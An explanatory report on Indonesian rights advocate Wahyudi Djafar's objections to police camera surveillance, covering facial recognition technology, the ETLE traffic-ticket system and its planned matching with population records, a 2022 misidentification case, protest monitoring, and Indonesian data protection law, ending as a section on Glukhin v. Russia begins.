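# Wahyudi Djafar on Facial Recognition and Camera Surveillance by Indonesian Authorities

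## Who is Wahyudi Djafar, and which surveillance systems are at issue?

Wahyudi Djafar is an Indonesian advocate for human rights and data protection who criticizes how the country's police and local governments use cameras in public places. Some of these cameras only record, while others send images to software that reads number plates or identifies people by their faces.

Wahyudi's fullest known statement on the subject dates from November 2019. Tito Karnavian, the home affairs minister, had asked regional governments to install more cameras connected to the police, and *Tito TV*, a Jakarta Post report (Tehusijarana, 2019), quoted Wahyudi's response. He was then deputy director of research at the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM), a human rights organisation in Jakarta that studies government policy and campaigns to change it. It has campaigned for a national data protection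 law, with an authority to investigate leaks.

By July 2021 Wahyudi was ELSAM's executive director. In VOI's *The Law On Personal Data Protection Is Necessary And Important*, he complained that he had never seen an accountable report showing that anyone had resolved a data leak. By December 2025 he had co-founded another group, Raksha Initiatives. Aswara (2025), in *Civil Coalition criticizes Cybersecurity Bill for ignoring human rights*, quoted him as its co-founder, arguing that cybersecurity policy must protect individuals and that the military should stay out of threats short of cyber warfare. Cameras are one part of his wider work on data and security law. Most of the police systems now at issue came into use after the 2019 interview, so his remarks then apply to them only by extension.

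### How software recognises a face

Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with stored faces. The software first finds a face in a photograph or video frame, and usually rotates and scales it to put the eyes in a standard position. A neural network, a program trained on many photographs of known people, then converts the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network so that templates of the same person are more alike than templates of different people. No single number in a template measures a feature such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes.

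The software compares two faces by calculating how similar their templates are. One common measure for two templates *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and drops towards zero when they have little in common. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score exceeds it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which link a face to the wrong person, but causes the software to miss more people whose photographs are poor.

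How much this matters depends on the task. When a bank checks whether a customer is the person on an identity card, it compares one face with one stored face. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one face with every face in a database to find out who the person is, and returns a list of candidates in order of similarity. The first candidate is the closest match in the database, but may be the wrong person, and always is if the right person is not in the database.

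The second task gets harder as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A check against a single stored face will almost never go wrong, but a search through 100 million faces at the same threshold would return about 100 strangers, perhaps with the right person among them. Operators can raise the threshold or have an officer examine the candidates, though both work less well on a blurred picture taken through a windscreen. Police can also search a short watchlist of wanted people, but the camera then scans everyone who walks past, so the number of errors grows with the size of the crowd.

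### Police and city systems since 2017

In The Jakarta Post's *Police to apply facial recognition CCTV to catch suspects* (2017), Ari Dono Sukmanto, the head of the national criminal investigation department, said that Indonesian police were developing a watchlist system with cameras that would sound an alarm when one of the most wanted fugitives walked past. The police planned to install the cameras in police stations, airports and harbours, and to take the fugitives' profiles from identity-card records and the police criminal database. Reports of actual use concern large events. The University of Oxford's *Indonesia* (2026), a country survey of AI in criminal justice, mentions face-identifying video systems at the Asian Games and the International Monetary Fund meetings, both held in Indonesia in 2018.

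Cities were meanwhile connecting ordinary CCTV to the police. In 2019 Tito named Makassar, in South Sulawesi, and Surabaya, in East Java, as two that already did this well, and Wahyudi said Jakarta had 7,000 cameras. Such a connection lets officers watch a street from a control room, but identifying people also requires CCTV analytics, software that searches or interprets footage automatically. At that point Tito had only proposed linking the cameras to Dukcapil, the ministry's directorate for population and civil registration records.

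The police system that has spread furthest is Electronic Traffic Law Enforcement (ETLE), a network of traffic cameras and electronic tickets. Jakarta's police introduced it on 25 November 2018, at first for simple violations such as running a red light, according to *Dinamika Penerapan Electronic Traffic Law Enforcement (ETLE) Dalam Rangka Mewujudkan Kamseltibcarlantas* (Tjahyono, Purwoko and Kusumaningrum, 2025), a study in the police's own research journal. The police launched the first phase of the national system in March 2021, according to the government's account, Sekretariat Kabinet's *National Police Launch Electronic Traffic Law Enforcement System* (2021). East Java's police have a similar system in patrol cars, called INCAR. The University of Oxford survey describes it as combining facial recognition, plate reading and a speed gun, and checking road users against official databases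 as the car drives.

A National Police team operates facial recognition cameras in public spaces in Nusantara, the new capital under construction on Borneo. Oscar Baskoro, who manages the city's smart-city projects, told Azhar in *Nusantara smart city improves quality of life with technology* that the cameras were used at the August 2024 Independence Day celebrations to recognise people "identified as criminals and dangerous under the law" and keep them out of the celebration area. This is close to what police had promised in 2017, but at a single site and for an event with many dignitaries.

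The police robots are a separate case because the Oxford researchers found none in formal use as of July 2026. In June 2025 the police publicly displayed humanoid robots with facial recognition and 360-degree cameras, along with robot dogs for detecting hazardous materials. They planned to deploy the dogs from 2026. Purchases are also weak evidence of a working system. EngageMedia's *Tracing the Indonesian Government’s AI Technology Procurement Track from 2021 to 2024* counts 264 government packages for AI technology, including facial recognition and ETLE equipment, worth 4.71 trillion rupiah in total. Agencies cancelled almost a quarter of the contracts without a clear explanation.

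### An ETLE case, from photograph to fine

When an ETLE camera photographs a car running a red light, software reads the number plate and the recording goes to a back office. The Indonesian National Police's regulation on traffic tickets based on electronic recordings, *Peraturan Kepolisian Negara Republik Indonesia Nomor 2 Tahun 2025* (2025), sets out the remaining steps.

An officer uses the screenshot to assess the type of violation, its time and place, and the plate, the driver's face or both. The officer then compares the result with the electronic vehicle register. If they match, police issue a confirmation letter to the vehicle's owner, the violator or both, and must send it within three days of signing. The letter can include a photograph of the vehicle and the driver's facial biometrics.

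The recipient has five days after the letter is sent to respond, through a website or app or at an ETLE post, and must state whether they admit the violation. If they admit it, police issue the ticket with a payment code. The recipient then has seven days to deposit the fine, after which officers prepare the file for a court hearing. Police block the vehicle's registration data if the recipient ignores the letter, fails to pay or denies the violation. A recipient who denies it must also go to an ETLE post to explain, so someone identified by mistake has to visit the police before any court has looked at the case.

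Herawati (September 2026) reported in *Kena Tilang ETLE Jangan Harap Beres Cuma Bayar Denda* that the police were strengthening ETLE with a system that connects them to courts and prosecutors and covers tickets, payments and records.

Few of the violations the cameras record reach the confirmation stage. Police recorded 8,335,692 violations from January to September 2025, according to the state news agency ANTARA. KatadataOTO's *8.3 Million Traffic Violators Successfully Issued ETLE Tickets* reports police figures that contradict its headline. Officers had validated 2,297,887 of the recordings, and 480,844 had been confirmed, about 6 per cent of the total recorded. Tjahyono and colleagues found some of the reasons in focus groups with traffic officers. Officers often have to check recordings by hand to catch misread plates. They could send only 15 to 20 confirmation letters a day, which must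 be the number for a single local office given the national totals. Many letters were returned because the address was unclear.

Coverage is also uneven. All regional forces had adopted ETLE by September 2022, yet when the same researchers surveyed 6,793 traffic officers in 12 regions in 2024, 27 per cent said their own unit did not have it. In Papua, nearly 80 per cent said so. Both can be true because a regional force may run cameras in its main city but none in outlying districts.

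The most recent national count from the police is more than a year old. On 9 October 2025 Agus Suryonugroho, then head of the police Traffic Corps, said that 1,641 ETLE units were in place, with a target of 3,000 to 5,000 in 2027, according to the Indonesian National Police's *INP Traffic Corps Targets 5,000 ETLEs to be Installed in 2027* (2025). Less than two weeks later, in VOI's *Manual Ticket Abandoned, Police Rely On ETLE 95 Percent In 2026*, he cited 1,263 units and said he wanted 5,000 by 2026. He may have been counting different things. An ETLE unit can be a fixed camera, a portable one, a handheld scanner with a phone, or a patrol car with eight cameras, so these figures don't show how many cameras there are.

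Much of the network was mobile in July 2023, when the police had 806 handheld devices and 65 in-vehicle sets alongside 433 fixed cameras, according to VOI's *Kakorlantas Says Indonesia Has 433 Static ETLE Cameras*. *Jakarta metro police launch mobile ETLE for real-time fines* (Azzahra, 2026) reports that Jakarta's police alone were using 40 handheld devices by January 2026.

### Matching drivers' faces with population records

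A license plate identifies a vehicle and leads police to its owner, who may not have been driving. If the plate is false, hidden or missing, it leads them to the wrong person or to nobody. In August 2026 the Traffic Corps presented facial recognition as the solution. According to the Indonesian National Police's *INP Traffic Corps to Install Face Recognition on ETLE System* (2026), ETLE cameras capture the driver's face and the system matches it with Dukcapil's population data, so that police can still identify the driver.

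I Made Agus Prasatya, the corps's director of law enforcement, gave reporters the reasons. *Korlantas Polri Terapkan Sistem Face Recognition Terintegrasi ETLE dan Data Dukcapil* (Yunizar, 2026) quoted him as saying that ETLE recorded 16,812 vehicles with false plates or none in the first half of 2026, and that motorcyclists accounted for 77 per cent of them. Drivers did this to escape ETLE tickets, to get around Jakarta's odd-even rule (which limits cars on certain roads by the last digit of the plate), or to cover their tracks after a crime or a hit-and-run. The 16,812 vehicles are few compared with the millions of violations ETLE records in a year, although the count may well miss good copies of other people's plates.

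The Indonesian National Police's *Facing the Growing TNKB Violations, Police to Implement Face Recognition Technology* (2026) also lists two uses beyond number plates: helping to detect road crimes and sending confirmation letters to the right people.

Without a usable plate, the police have no claimed identity to check, so the match with Dukcapil must in practice be a one-to-many search, though the police do not use that term. The 2025 regulation could cover both this kind of search and a check against a claimed identity, because it defines a violator's facial biometrics as technology to "identify or verify" who the driver is.

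The start date of facial recognition on ETLE cameras is less certain than the August announcements suggest. ANTARA reported in late 2022 that the Traffic Corps had introduced it for the same purpose, using data from Dukcapil and the police's fingerprint identification system. The Oxford survey dates an ETLE version with facial recognition to March 2023. Yet in October 2025, Suryonugroho said in VOI's *Closed Number Plates Will Not Survive Tickets* that ETLE could not ticket a vehicle with a covered plate and officers would have to ticket it by hand.

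Perhaps the feature existed but few cameras had it. Another possibility is that face matches may have given investigators names without producing tickets, because under the regulation a recording that does not agree with the vehicle register goes to a special inquiry rather than straight to a confirmation letter. The August 2026 statements do not settle the point. Their headlines refer to technology that police will install, while their text refers to technology already in place, and neither gives the number of cameras that match faces. *Indonesia adds facial recognition to electronic traffic enforcement* (2026), from the trade publication ID Tech Wire, points out that the police also have not said what similarity score counts as a match, how long they keep the images, or how they review a possible match.

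## What does he object to, and do later cases bear him out?

In 2019 Wahyudi was responding to a plan by Tito Karnavian, who had led the National Police until he became home affairs minister that October. Tito wanted regional governments to build CCTV systems connected to the local police, and he repeated the request at a meeting of provincial governments on 26 November. He said the cameras could also be connected to Dukcapil for facial recognition, fingerprint matching and other uses of its data.

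Tito argued, as Tehusijarana reported, that giving police access to the cameras would help them respond faster, make criminals think twice, and make the public feel comfortable and safe. Faster responses are easy to believe, since officers watching a screen don't have to wait for someone to call them. Deterrence is harder to judge, because Tito cited Makassar and Surabaya as models but his reported remarks include no crime figures for either city. People might also feel safer even if the cameras did not reduce crime.

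Police were already turning to Dukcapil in individual cases. In July 2019 a police spokesman said investigators would work with it to analyse a sketch of the person who had thrown acid at Novel Baswedan, an anti-corruption investigator, according to Tempo's *Novel Baswedan Team Cooperates with Dukcapil to Find Attacker* (2019). Such requests concern one suspect, whereas a permanent connection between Dukcapil and city cameras would make it possible to look up anyone the cameras record.

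### What Wahyudi said about city cameras

Wahyudi accepted crime prevention and greater security as aims, and he did not ask for the cameras to be removed. But he said there should be "clear limits", and that without them the government would be infringing on people's rights.

Djafar said Jakarta had 7,000 cameras but no clear regulations on where to put them or how to use them. Events earlier that year support his point about how they were used. After deadly riots in the capital on 21 and 22 May, Adrianus Meliala of the Ombudsman, the state body that oversees public services, visited the police traffic centre. *Jakarta's surveillance system in spotlight after May 22 riots* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports that he found the city and the police sharing footage in "informal" ways. Officers needed the city's permission to view its cameras in their control room, and on 3 June the governor gave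 permission for the riot investigation.

Adrianus wanted the opposite of what Wahyudi wanted. He urged the city and the police to build an automated, integrated system because asking for permission slowed security and rescue work. That complaint is fair in an emergency, but the request was also the only point at which someone outside the police could refuse. An automatic connection removes that check unless a written rule replaces it.

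Wahyudi also worried about who runs the cameras. Regional governments often hire private companies to install and operate them, and he asked who would be responsible for a leak once the system was connected to Dukcapil. The connection makes a leak more serious because footage already matched to population records could name people who would otherwise mostly be strangers to the viewer, and show where they were and when.

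Who owned which camera was still unclear in June 2026, when students protested near the Hotel Indonesia roundabout in central Jakarta and a social media user claimed that the cameras there were off. The governor's spokesman, Chico Hakim, replied that the city had ten cameras at the site and that they were working. Many others there did not belong to the city, and he could not say whether those were on, according to Girsang (2026), in *Jakarta denies claims CCTV at HI roundabout was disabled during student protest*. A person filmed at the roundabout would therefore have trouble finding out whom to ask, though none of this means that a private operator has leaked anything.

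Wahyudi also pointed out that anyone could watch several of Jakarta's cameras online, which he thought increased the risk to privacy. Online viewing was still possible on 27 August 2026, when Pratiwi (2026), in *Demo 27 Agustus di DPR, Pantau Situasi Massa dan Lalu Lintas*, told readers they could use online CCTV to follow the crowd and traffic during a demonstration outside parliament. Limits on what the police may do would not stop a viewer from saving pictures from such a feed and, if they are sharp enough, comparing the faces with photographs on social media.

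Later events complicate this objection most, because protesters have wanted the feeds open. Stratsea's *After the Riots* (2025), a commentary on that year's unrest, describes how a public traffic camera in Solo went dark on 1 September as demonstrators gathered at the city council building. In Yogyakarta, the public feed showed a quiet square despite a planned protest. Officials blamed technical overload. *After the Riots* complains that the authorities could keep watching while citizens could not. Closing every feed would address Wahyudi's worry about privacy but remove one of the few ways the public can watch the police. Feeds too low in resolution to show a face would partly meet both concerns, though he is not on record as proposing them.

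His last objection, that people had no clear way to report misuse of the system, still looks right. Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the communications ministry was only preparing a task force for a personal data protection authority, and that the draft presidential regulation was in its final stage and before the president. In the meantime, people can complain to the Ombudsman about public services, but they first have to find out that someone has misused footage of them.

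### The same objections applied to traffic cameras

Searches in Indonesian found no comment by Wahyudi or ELSAM on ETLE, though one may exist. The analysis below applies his 2019 objections to a system he was not discussing.

As long as ETLE only reads number plates, it meets some of them better than Jakarta's CCTV did. The 2025 police regulation lists the violations it covers, including speeding, riding without a proper helmet and driving without a seat belt. Officers who handle the cases must be trained in ETLE, and the police run the back office that receives the recordings, so it is fairly clear who would answer for a leak. Since the recordings go to that office, the objection to open feeds does not seem to apply.

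Even so, the regulation sets no criteria for where to put cameras and no date for deleting the results, which go into a database of violations. Supervision is internal, with traffic officers overseeing the back office and reporting at least once a month to their own police chiefs. A driver who receives a letter can deny the violation, but this process doesn't help someone whose journeys an officer looked up out of curiosity, because that person receives no letter.

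Matching faces with population records revives the objections that plate reading had partly resolved. The regulation allows officers to assess a driver's face, but the only database it requires them to check is the vehicle register, and it does not mention Dukcapil. Two institutions would now share responsibility for the data, which is the situation Wahyudi asked about in 2019. Face matching also reaches far more people than plate reading, which leads only to people who have registered a vehicle. A face search can return any adult whose photograph is in the population database, including people who have never driven.

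Errors in face matching are also harder to catch. If software misreads a plate, the officer can compare the vehicle in the picture with the one in the register and notice, for example, that a motorcycle has come up as a van. The police want face matching for vehicles with false or missing plates, and officers can't use the register to check those matches in the same way.

Officials defend ETLE mainly as a way to prevent bribery. In VOI's *KSP Praises Korlantas' Steps To Expand ETLE Cameras To Order Traffic*, Agus Suryonugroho, then head of the Traffic Corps, said in December 2025 that it left no room for "transactional" contact and that everything was on record. An adviser from the Presidential Staff Office added in the same article that it reduced physical interaction and made sure that fines reached the state's accounts. Jakarta's police gave the same reason for wanting more cameras. They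 reported 421,322 paid cases from January to November 2025, about nine in ten of those confirmed, according to Katadata's *Jakarta Metropolitan Police Plans to Add ETLE to Minimize Illegal Levies*.

This argument is convincing even without figures for bribes before and after ETLE, because a driver who pays through a bank has no officer to bribe. It also lends some support to face matching, since the alternative for a vehicle without a readable plate is for an officer to stop it at the roadside. The benefit is smaller for people who deny a violation, because they have to visit an ETLE post and deal with an officer there.

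The safety claim is weaker. Suryonugroho credited electronic tickets with reducing fatal accidents, and VOI's *Reduce Accidents, Police Accelerate ETLE Expansion To 5,000 Points Until 2027* reports that he cited a 19.8 per cent drop in traffic deaths in the first half of 2025. Without a comparison of roads with and without cameras, the drop could have other causes. He also said in December that ETLE was all for safety and had "no other purpose". Eight months later, under his successor, the police listed detecting road crimes among the benefits of adding facial recognition. Catching hit-and-run drivers is arguably road safety too, but the list of uses grew without a published rule on where it should end, which is close to what Wahyudi meant by limits.

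### The wrong man in the Ade Armando case

Jakarta's police had already matched faces with Dukcapil's records in a criminal case in April 2022. On 11 April, students rallied outside parliament against rumoured plans to allow a third presidential term and postpone the 2024 election. Men who had mixed with the students kicked and punched Ade Armando, a University of Indonesia lecturer known as a supporter of President Joko Widodo and a critic of hardline Muslim groups. He and at least six police officers who confronted the mob while rescuing him went to hospital.

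Investigators took faces from video of the attack and compared them with the population database. Two days after the rally, the police announced they had arrested three men and were looking for two more. Their spokesman, Endra Zulpan, said the facial recognition system had identified "them", but *Police use facial recognition tech to identify suspects in brutal attack* (Wijaya and Fikri, 2022) does not make clear whether he meant all five or only the two still at large.

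Even on the narrower reading, this was a useful result. Zulpan said the suspects did not know each other and had joined in spontaneously, so arresting one would not have led the police to the next. Face matching suits that kind of case better than most other methods.

The system also picked out Abdul Manaf. Police looked for him as a suspect and questioned him after finding him in Karawang, a town in West Java. Neighbours told them he had been there on the day of the rally. On 13 April Zulpan announced that Manaf had not been involved, according to VOI's *Police Misidentify The Perpetrator Of Ade Armando's Beating*.

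Zulpan blamed the misidentification on a hat. He said the attacker in the video was wearing one and had a similar build to Abdul Manaf, so the match was not "100 percent", and that Abdul Manaf looked different when officers met him without a hat. This is a plausible reason for the software to return a poor candidate, since a hat can cover the hairline and shade the eyes, which lowers the right person's similarity score and makes it easier for a stranger to rank first. But the hat was visible in the video from the start, and it doesn't explain why the police treated Abdul Manaf as a suspect before anyone had checked where he was on Monday.

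A strong alibi corrected the error. Abdul Manaf was in another town, among people who could vouch for him. A student who resembled the attacker and had stood peacefully in the same crowd would have had no such defence, because he would have been at the scene.

The public accounts don't contain enough information to calculate the error rate. If the software supplied all six names, at least one in six was wrong, or at least one in three if it supplied only Abdul Manaf and the two men still at large. Both figures assume that the police identified everyone else correctly, which an arrest does not prove.

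A wrong name is unsurprising when the database is so large. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a search through 100 million faces returns about 100 strangers. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe the system the police used. If the right person is also on the list, a name picked at random has a 1 in 101 chance of being his. Ranking the candidates by similarity improves those odds a great deal when the picture is sharp, but much less when the man is wearing a hat. The operator could set a stricter threshold, so that strangers match only once in 100 million comparisons. The search would then return one wrong candidate on average, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one if errors are independent, but it would also be more likely to miss the man in the hat.

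The same calculation gives a more troubling result for ETLE because the police would run the search so often. If all 16,812 vehicles it recorded with false or missing plates in the first half of 2026 yielded a usable face, searches at the looser setting would produce about 1.7 million wrong candidates. The police could check only the top few for each driver, but someone would still have to decide whether the best match was good enough, and the police would not send a detective somewhere like Karawang to talk to neighbours over a traffic fine.

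The case gives weight to Wahyudi's complaint about the lack of a way to report misuse, because Abdul Manaf depended on the police to discover their own mistake. They did so quickly, in a case that drew national attention. The case does not confirm a prediction, since Wahyudi did not warn of false matches in his quoted remarks from 2019.

### Cameras and online monitoring during protests

Demonstrations over benefits for members of parliament began in Jakarta on 25 August 2025 and became the largest recent test of how the authorities watch protesters. They spread to nearly 50 cities after a police armoured van ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle driver, on 28 August. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported riots, arson and deaths, and said the authorities detained more than 3,000 people.

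Most of the evidence of surveillance from those weeks concerns phones and social media. Stratsea reports that the Advocacy Team for Democracy (TAUD) logged 369 complaints of digital monitoring between 25 August and 8 September. One allegation was that cyber police in Semarang could see people's WhatsApp statuses. These complaints are unconfirmed, and they are not evidence about street cameras. Two of the three protest organisers whose arrests Human Rights Watch describes as apparently arbitrary had been posting on Instagram or X, so police could have found them without cameras.

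Wahyudi's present organisation, Raksha Initiatives, joined a coalition that objected when the military's cyber unit searched the internet for evidence against Ferry Irwandi, head of the company Malaka Project, and took its findings to the police. *Cyber patrols* (Fajri, 2025) reports that the coalition said the unit should stick to external threats, but it does not name Wahyudi. No statement by him, ELSAM or Raksha about cameras at protests has been found.

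The most direct evidence of the purpose of the cameras themselves comes from a Jakarta official. After somebody damaged a public camera in Pejompongan during the protest on 25 August, Budi Awaluddin, who heads the city's communication and informatics office, told ANTARA (2025) that the damage was "likely aimed at preventing identification of demonstrators". He called the camera crucial for security and law enforcement, especially during unrest, and said that the city respected the right to protest as long as people used it responsibly. He did not mention facial recognition, and an officer can identify someone from footage by eye. But he assumed that the cameras could be used to identify demonstrators, and he did not limit this to people suspected of a crime.

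The authorities' best argument comes from investigations, since some attacks would be harder to solve with fewer cameras. After Affan died under a police van, the National Human Rights Commission wrote to agencies along the van's route for footage from before, during and after his death, according to VOI's *Komnas HAM Gather CCTV Footage To Check The Facts* (2025). The Indonesian National Police's *Police Secured 86 CCTV Cameras in Uncovering the Attacker of KontraS Activist* (2026) reports that police secured 86 cameras in March 2026 after someone threw acid at Andrie Yunus, the deputy coordinator of the human rights group KontraS, and that the footage showed the attack.

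In both cases, though, investigators began with a crime and looked for footage from a known place and time. They did not need software that identifies everyone in a crowd, or a permanent connection to population records. They also did not depend only on the state's cameras. The video of Affan's death that brought people into the streets came from a cleaner's phone.

Scanning a crowd can deter people from lawful protest even if the police never arrest anyone by mistake. People deciding whether to join a march usually count on being anonymous in the crowd. If cameras can identify them, the police can come to their homes weeks later, and a record of their attendance may outlast the government that collected it. Marchers cannot tell from the street whether a camera only records or also matches faces, so a careful person assumes it does both. People with the most to lose, such as civil servants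 or students on scholarships, have the strongest reason to stay at home. The 2022 case adds a further risk, that a peaceful marcher may be mistaken for someone who was not peaceful.

Groups outside Indonesia share this concern. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) lists protests first among its examples of authoritarian uses of facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) argues that picking individuals out of a crowd adds little to security and undermines fundamental rights. The leads Jakarta's police got in 2022 cast some doubt on the claim about security.

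No one knows how many Indonesians have stayed away from protests because of cameras. Human Rights Watch found that many protesters and organisers had gone into hiding in 2025, but they feared arrest for treason or terrorism, and Stratsea's account of self-censorship is mostly about what people post online. Given the thousands of detentions and the tear gas, cameras were probably a small part of what frightened people, though they could make the threat of arrest more credible to protesters who got home safely.

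In October 2026 the police were preparing body cameras for officers who guard demonstrations, to strengthen supervision of those officers, according to *Polisi Pengawal Demo Bakal Dilengkapi Bodycam, Kapolri Ungkap Tujuannya* (Simbolon, 2026). That is an obvious reform after Affan's death, but the cameras would also film protesters from close enough to make their faces easy to match.

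## What legal limits and oversight does he ask for, and which exist?

Wahyudi's main demand in 2019 was for a data protection law. The bill was stuck in parliament when Tito raised his plan for linked city cameras, and Wahyudi told Tehusijarana that parliament should pass it soon to settle who may conduct surveillance and in what situations. He also wanted rules on camera use, someone answerable for the footage and a way to report misuse, though he mostly expressed these demands by complaining that such safeguards were missing.

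As a comparison, Djafar said the European Union requires governments to post signs about cameras and to destroy the footage every seven days. He presumably wanted something similar for Indonesia, though he did not quite say so. He was broadly right about the signs, but EU law has no general seven-day rule. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, sets no number of days but requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Two months after the interview, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines advising operators to erase most footage within a few days and to give stronger reasons for keeping it beyond 72 hours. A separate directive covers police footage and leaves each country to set time limits or regular reviews.

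By July 2021 he was also calling for a data protection authority. VOI reported him arguing that the authority would carry out forensic investigations, determine whether a particular person's data had been leaked, and give courts the evidence to award compensation. Victims can rarely prove that their data was leaked. Drivers have the same problem with camera footage, because they cannot see who looked up a recording. Parliament wanted the authority to be independent, while the communications ministry wanted to run it. Wahyudi said only that the two should find common ground.

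### Why it matters who makes the law

In Indonesia, a call for a law is generally a call for an act of parliament, and Wahyudi helped establish that meaning. He was one of three petitioners who asked the Constitutional Court to annul Article 31(4) of the 2008 Law on Electronic Information and Transactions, according to Hukumonline's *Calls for a Wiretapping Law After MK Annuls an Article*. That article left the procedure for intercepting communications to a government regulation, which ministers can write without parliament.

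The court granted the petition in full on 24 February 2011, in case 5/PUU-VIII/2010. The judges held that interception infringes the right to privacy and that the state may limit this right only through an Act, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Arrangement on Wiring by Government Regulation, Unconstitutional* (2011). In Republika's *Guru Besar USU* (2026), OK Saidin, a law professor at the University of North Sumatra, complained that Indonesia still had no interception law 15 years after the court raised the need for one.

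In June 2024, parliament was revising the National Police Law. The draft let police wiretap in accordance with a law on wiretapping, but Ahmad Mustafad Vauzi, a programme manager at ELSAM, pointed out that no such law existed. *ELSAM questions giving police wiretapping powers under National Police Bill* (Movanita, 2024) reports his view that a single legal article was open to very broad interpretation. He wanted a separate law with detailed rules, and said wiretaps had to be lawful and proportional. This was ELSAM's position, and nothing connects Wahyudi personally with the statement.

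Wahyudi's recent writing on security law concerns the cybersecurity bill. In *The militarization of Indonesia's cybersecurity framework*, Djafar and Al Araf (2025) objected that the bill's aims put national interests first and did not mention protecting individuals. They also warned that supervisory agencies in different sectors would overlap, a concern close to his 2019 question about who would answer for a leak. They opposed making the bill's code of ethics for artificial intelligence binding, arguing that ethics is voluntary by nature. He therefore seems unlikely to accept a police code of ethics on facial recognition in place of enforceable limits, though the article was about a different subject.

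### What the PDP Law gives him

In 2022, parliament passed the PDP Law, the data protection law he had asked for. Article 17 allows devices that process images in public places for security, disaster prevention and traffic management, on condition that the operator displays a notice and does not use them to identify anyone. For most operators, this is stricter than anything Wahyudi asked for in 2019. But the article lifts both conditions for crime prevention and law enforcement, in accordance with other legislation. Any such limits on the police, whose access to cameras prompted his remarks, must therefore come from other laws.

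The law treats biometric data, including facial data, as a specific category that needs more care. Inside Indonesia's *Street photography, data, and consent*, a piece about photographers who sell searchable pictures of joggers, says Article 20 requires consent to process such data. But Article 20 also allows processing on other grounds, including a legal obligation and the exercise of official authority, so the police don't need a driver's permission.

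The right to deletion is also weaker against the police. People can normally demand that an organisation delete data it has processed unlawfully, and can object to a decision that a computer makes alone. Article 15 suspends several rights in the interests of law enforcement, including the general right to deletion and the right to object, but only where the authorities are carrying out an Act. This raises again the question the Constitutional Court answered in 2011.

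Article 34 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and its examples include biometric data, large-scale processing, systematic monitoring and dataset matching. ETLE face matching fits all four. Article 50 exempts law enforcement from several duties but does not list this one. Drivers could learn from a published assessment how long police keep the images and what happens after a possible match, neither of which the police have disclosed.

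Wahyudi's question about private contractors has a better answer than it had in 2019. The law makes the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, responsible for contractors working on its behalf. That includes software companies such as Nodeflux. *AI use in Indonesia's criminal justice system*, from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, reports that Nodeflux developed the ETLE system. If the police and Dukcapil are joint controllers, the law requires them to agree on their roles and appoint a shared contact. Drivers would need to see that agreement to know whom to hold responsible.

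Much of this still lacks detail. In January, Kuniawan (2026) reported in *Indonesia's biometric SIM registration rules spark data-protection concerns* that critics of the government's decision to require face scans for SIM card registration had pointed to the missing implementing regulations under the PDP Law. Officials are therefore collecting more face scans before they have finished the rules for protecting them.

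### The three-part test applied to ETLE

Human rights lawyers usually judge surveillance by legality, necessity and proportionality. It must be allowed by a clear law, serve a legitimate aim that milder means could not achieve, and do no more harm than good. For Indonesia, the main treaty source of this test is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the country joined in 2006. The article prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy but does not mention necessity or proportionality. Those requirements come from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about a Tasmanian ban on sex between men, the committee held that interference must be proportional to its purpose and necessary in the circumstances.

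In 2019, Wahyudi called for a law and said that safety needs to be balanced with safeguards. ELSAM cited lawfulness and proportionality when it discussed wiretaps. Neither Wahyudi nor ELSAM is known to have applied that test to ETLE, so the reasoning below should not be attributed to them.

**Legality.** Neither the 2009 traffic law nor the population administration law describes comparing one driver's face with everyone else's, but the police have a respectable argument that together they permit a camera that looks up a driver. The traffic law allows electronic equipment for enforcement and lets courts accept the results as evidence, and the population administration law allows the use of population data for law enforcement. Few people who gave a photograph for an identity card would have expected the police to compare it with drivers' faces.

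The 2025 police regulation mentions drivers' facial biometrics, but it is not an Act and ranks below the kind of government regulation that the Constitutional Court refused to accept for interception. The Indonesian National Police based it on the 2002 police law and a 2012 government regulation on vehicle checks, without citing the PDP Law. A court might decide that a face on a public road deserves less protection than a phone call. The cameras still have a much firmer legal basis than the population-wide search.

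Catching people who hide their plates to escape a fine or a hit-and-run investigation is a legitimate aim, but the aim is broader than that. The regulation's list of violations ends with a catch-all for any other violation under existing legislation, and the police also expect face matching to help detect road crimes. This breadth makes it harder to say what the search is necessary for.

**Necessity.** In the police's favour, ID Tech Wire describes facial recognition as a supplement for when plate reading fails, so the police apparently do not need to search for every driver. Even in those cases, they have less intrusive options. A camera can alert a patrol to a motorcycle without a plate, and officers can stop it further on. When a plate is readable but the owner denies driving, officers can compare the camera image with only the owner's photograph.

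Helmets raise a more practical doubt, because most of the plate violations involved motorcyclists, who must wear them by law. A full-face helmet or a mask hides most of the face from the camera. The police have not published how many riders they identified by face and could not have caught otherwise. Patrols can't be everywhere, though, and a hit-and-run driver may be gone before one arrives. The necessity of facial recognition is therefore easier to show for a serious crash than for an evaded ticket.

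**Proportionality.** The search covers nearly the whole adult population. More than 170 million residents have received the electronic identity card linked to the central population database, according to Nationality For All, a group that works on statelessness. If all their photographs are searchable, a search for one driver would return many strangers even at a very low error rate.

A defender of the system could argue, mostly correctly, that a comparison lasting a fraction of a second does almost nothing to the people it rules out. The harm falls on the few whose names come up, as Abdul Manaf's did in 2022, and on everyone if officials later use the same connection for something else. That harm may be worth accepting to find a driver who left someone dying in the road, but it looks excessive for a fine, particularly without published safeguards.

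### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test in *Glukhin v. Russia*, the first decision on facial recognition by an international tribunal, according to Zalnieriute (2023, *Glukhin v. Russia. App. No. 11519/20. Judgment*). The judgment does not bind Indonesia, which is outside the court's jurisdiction.

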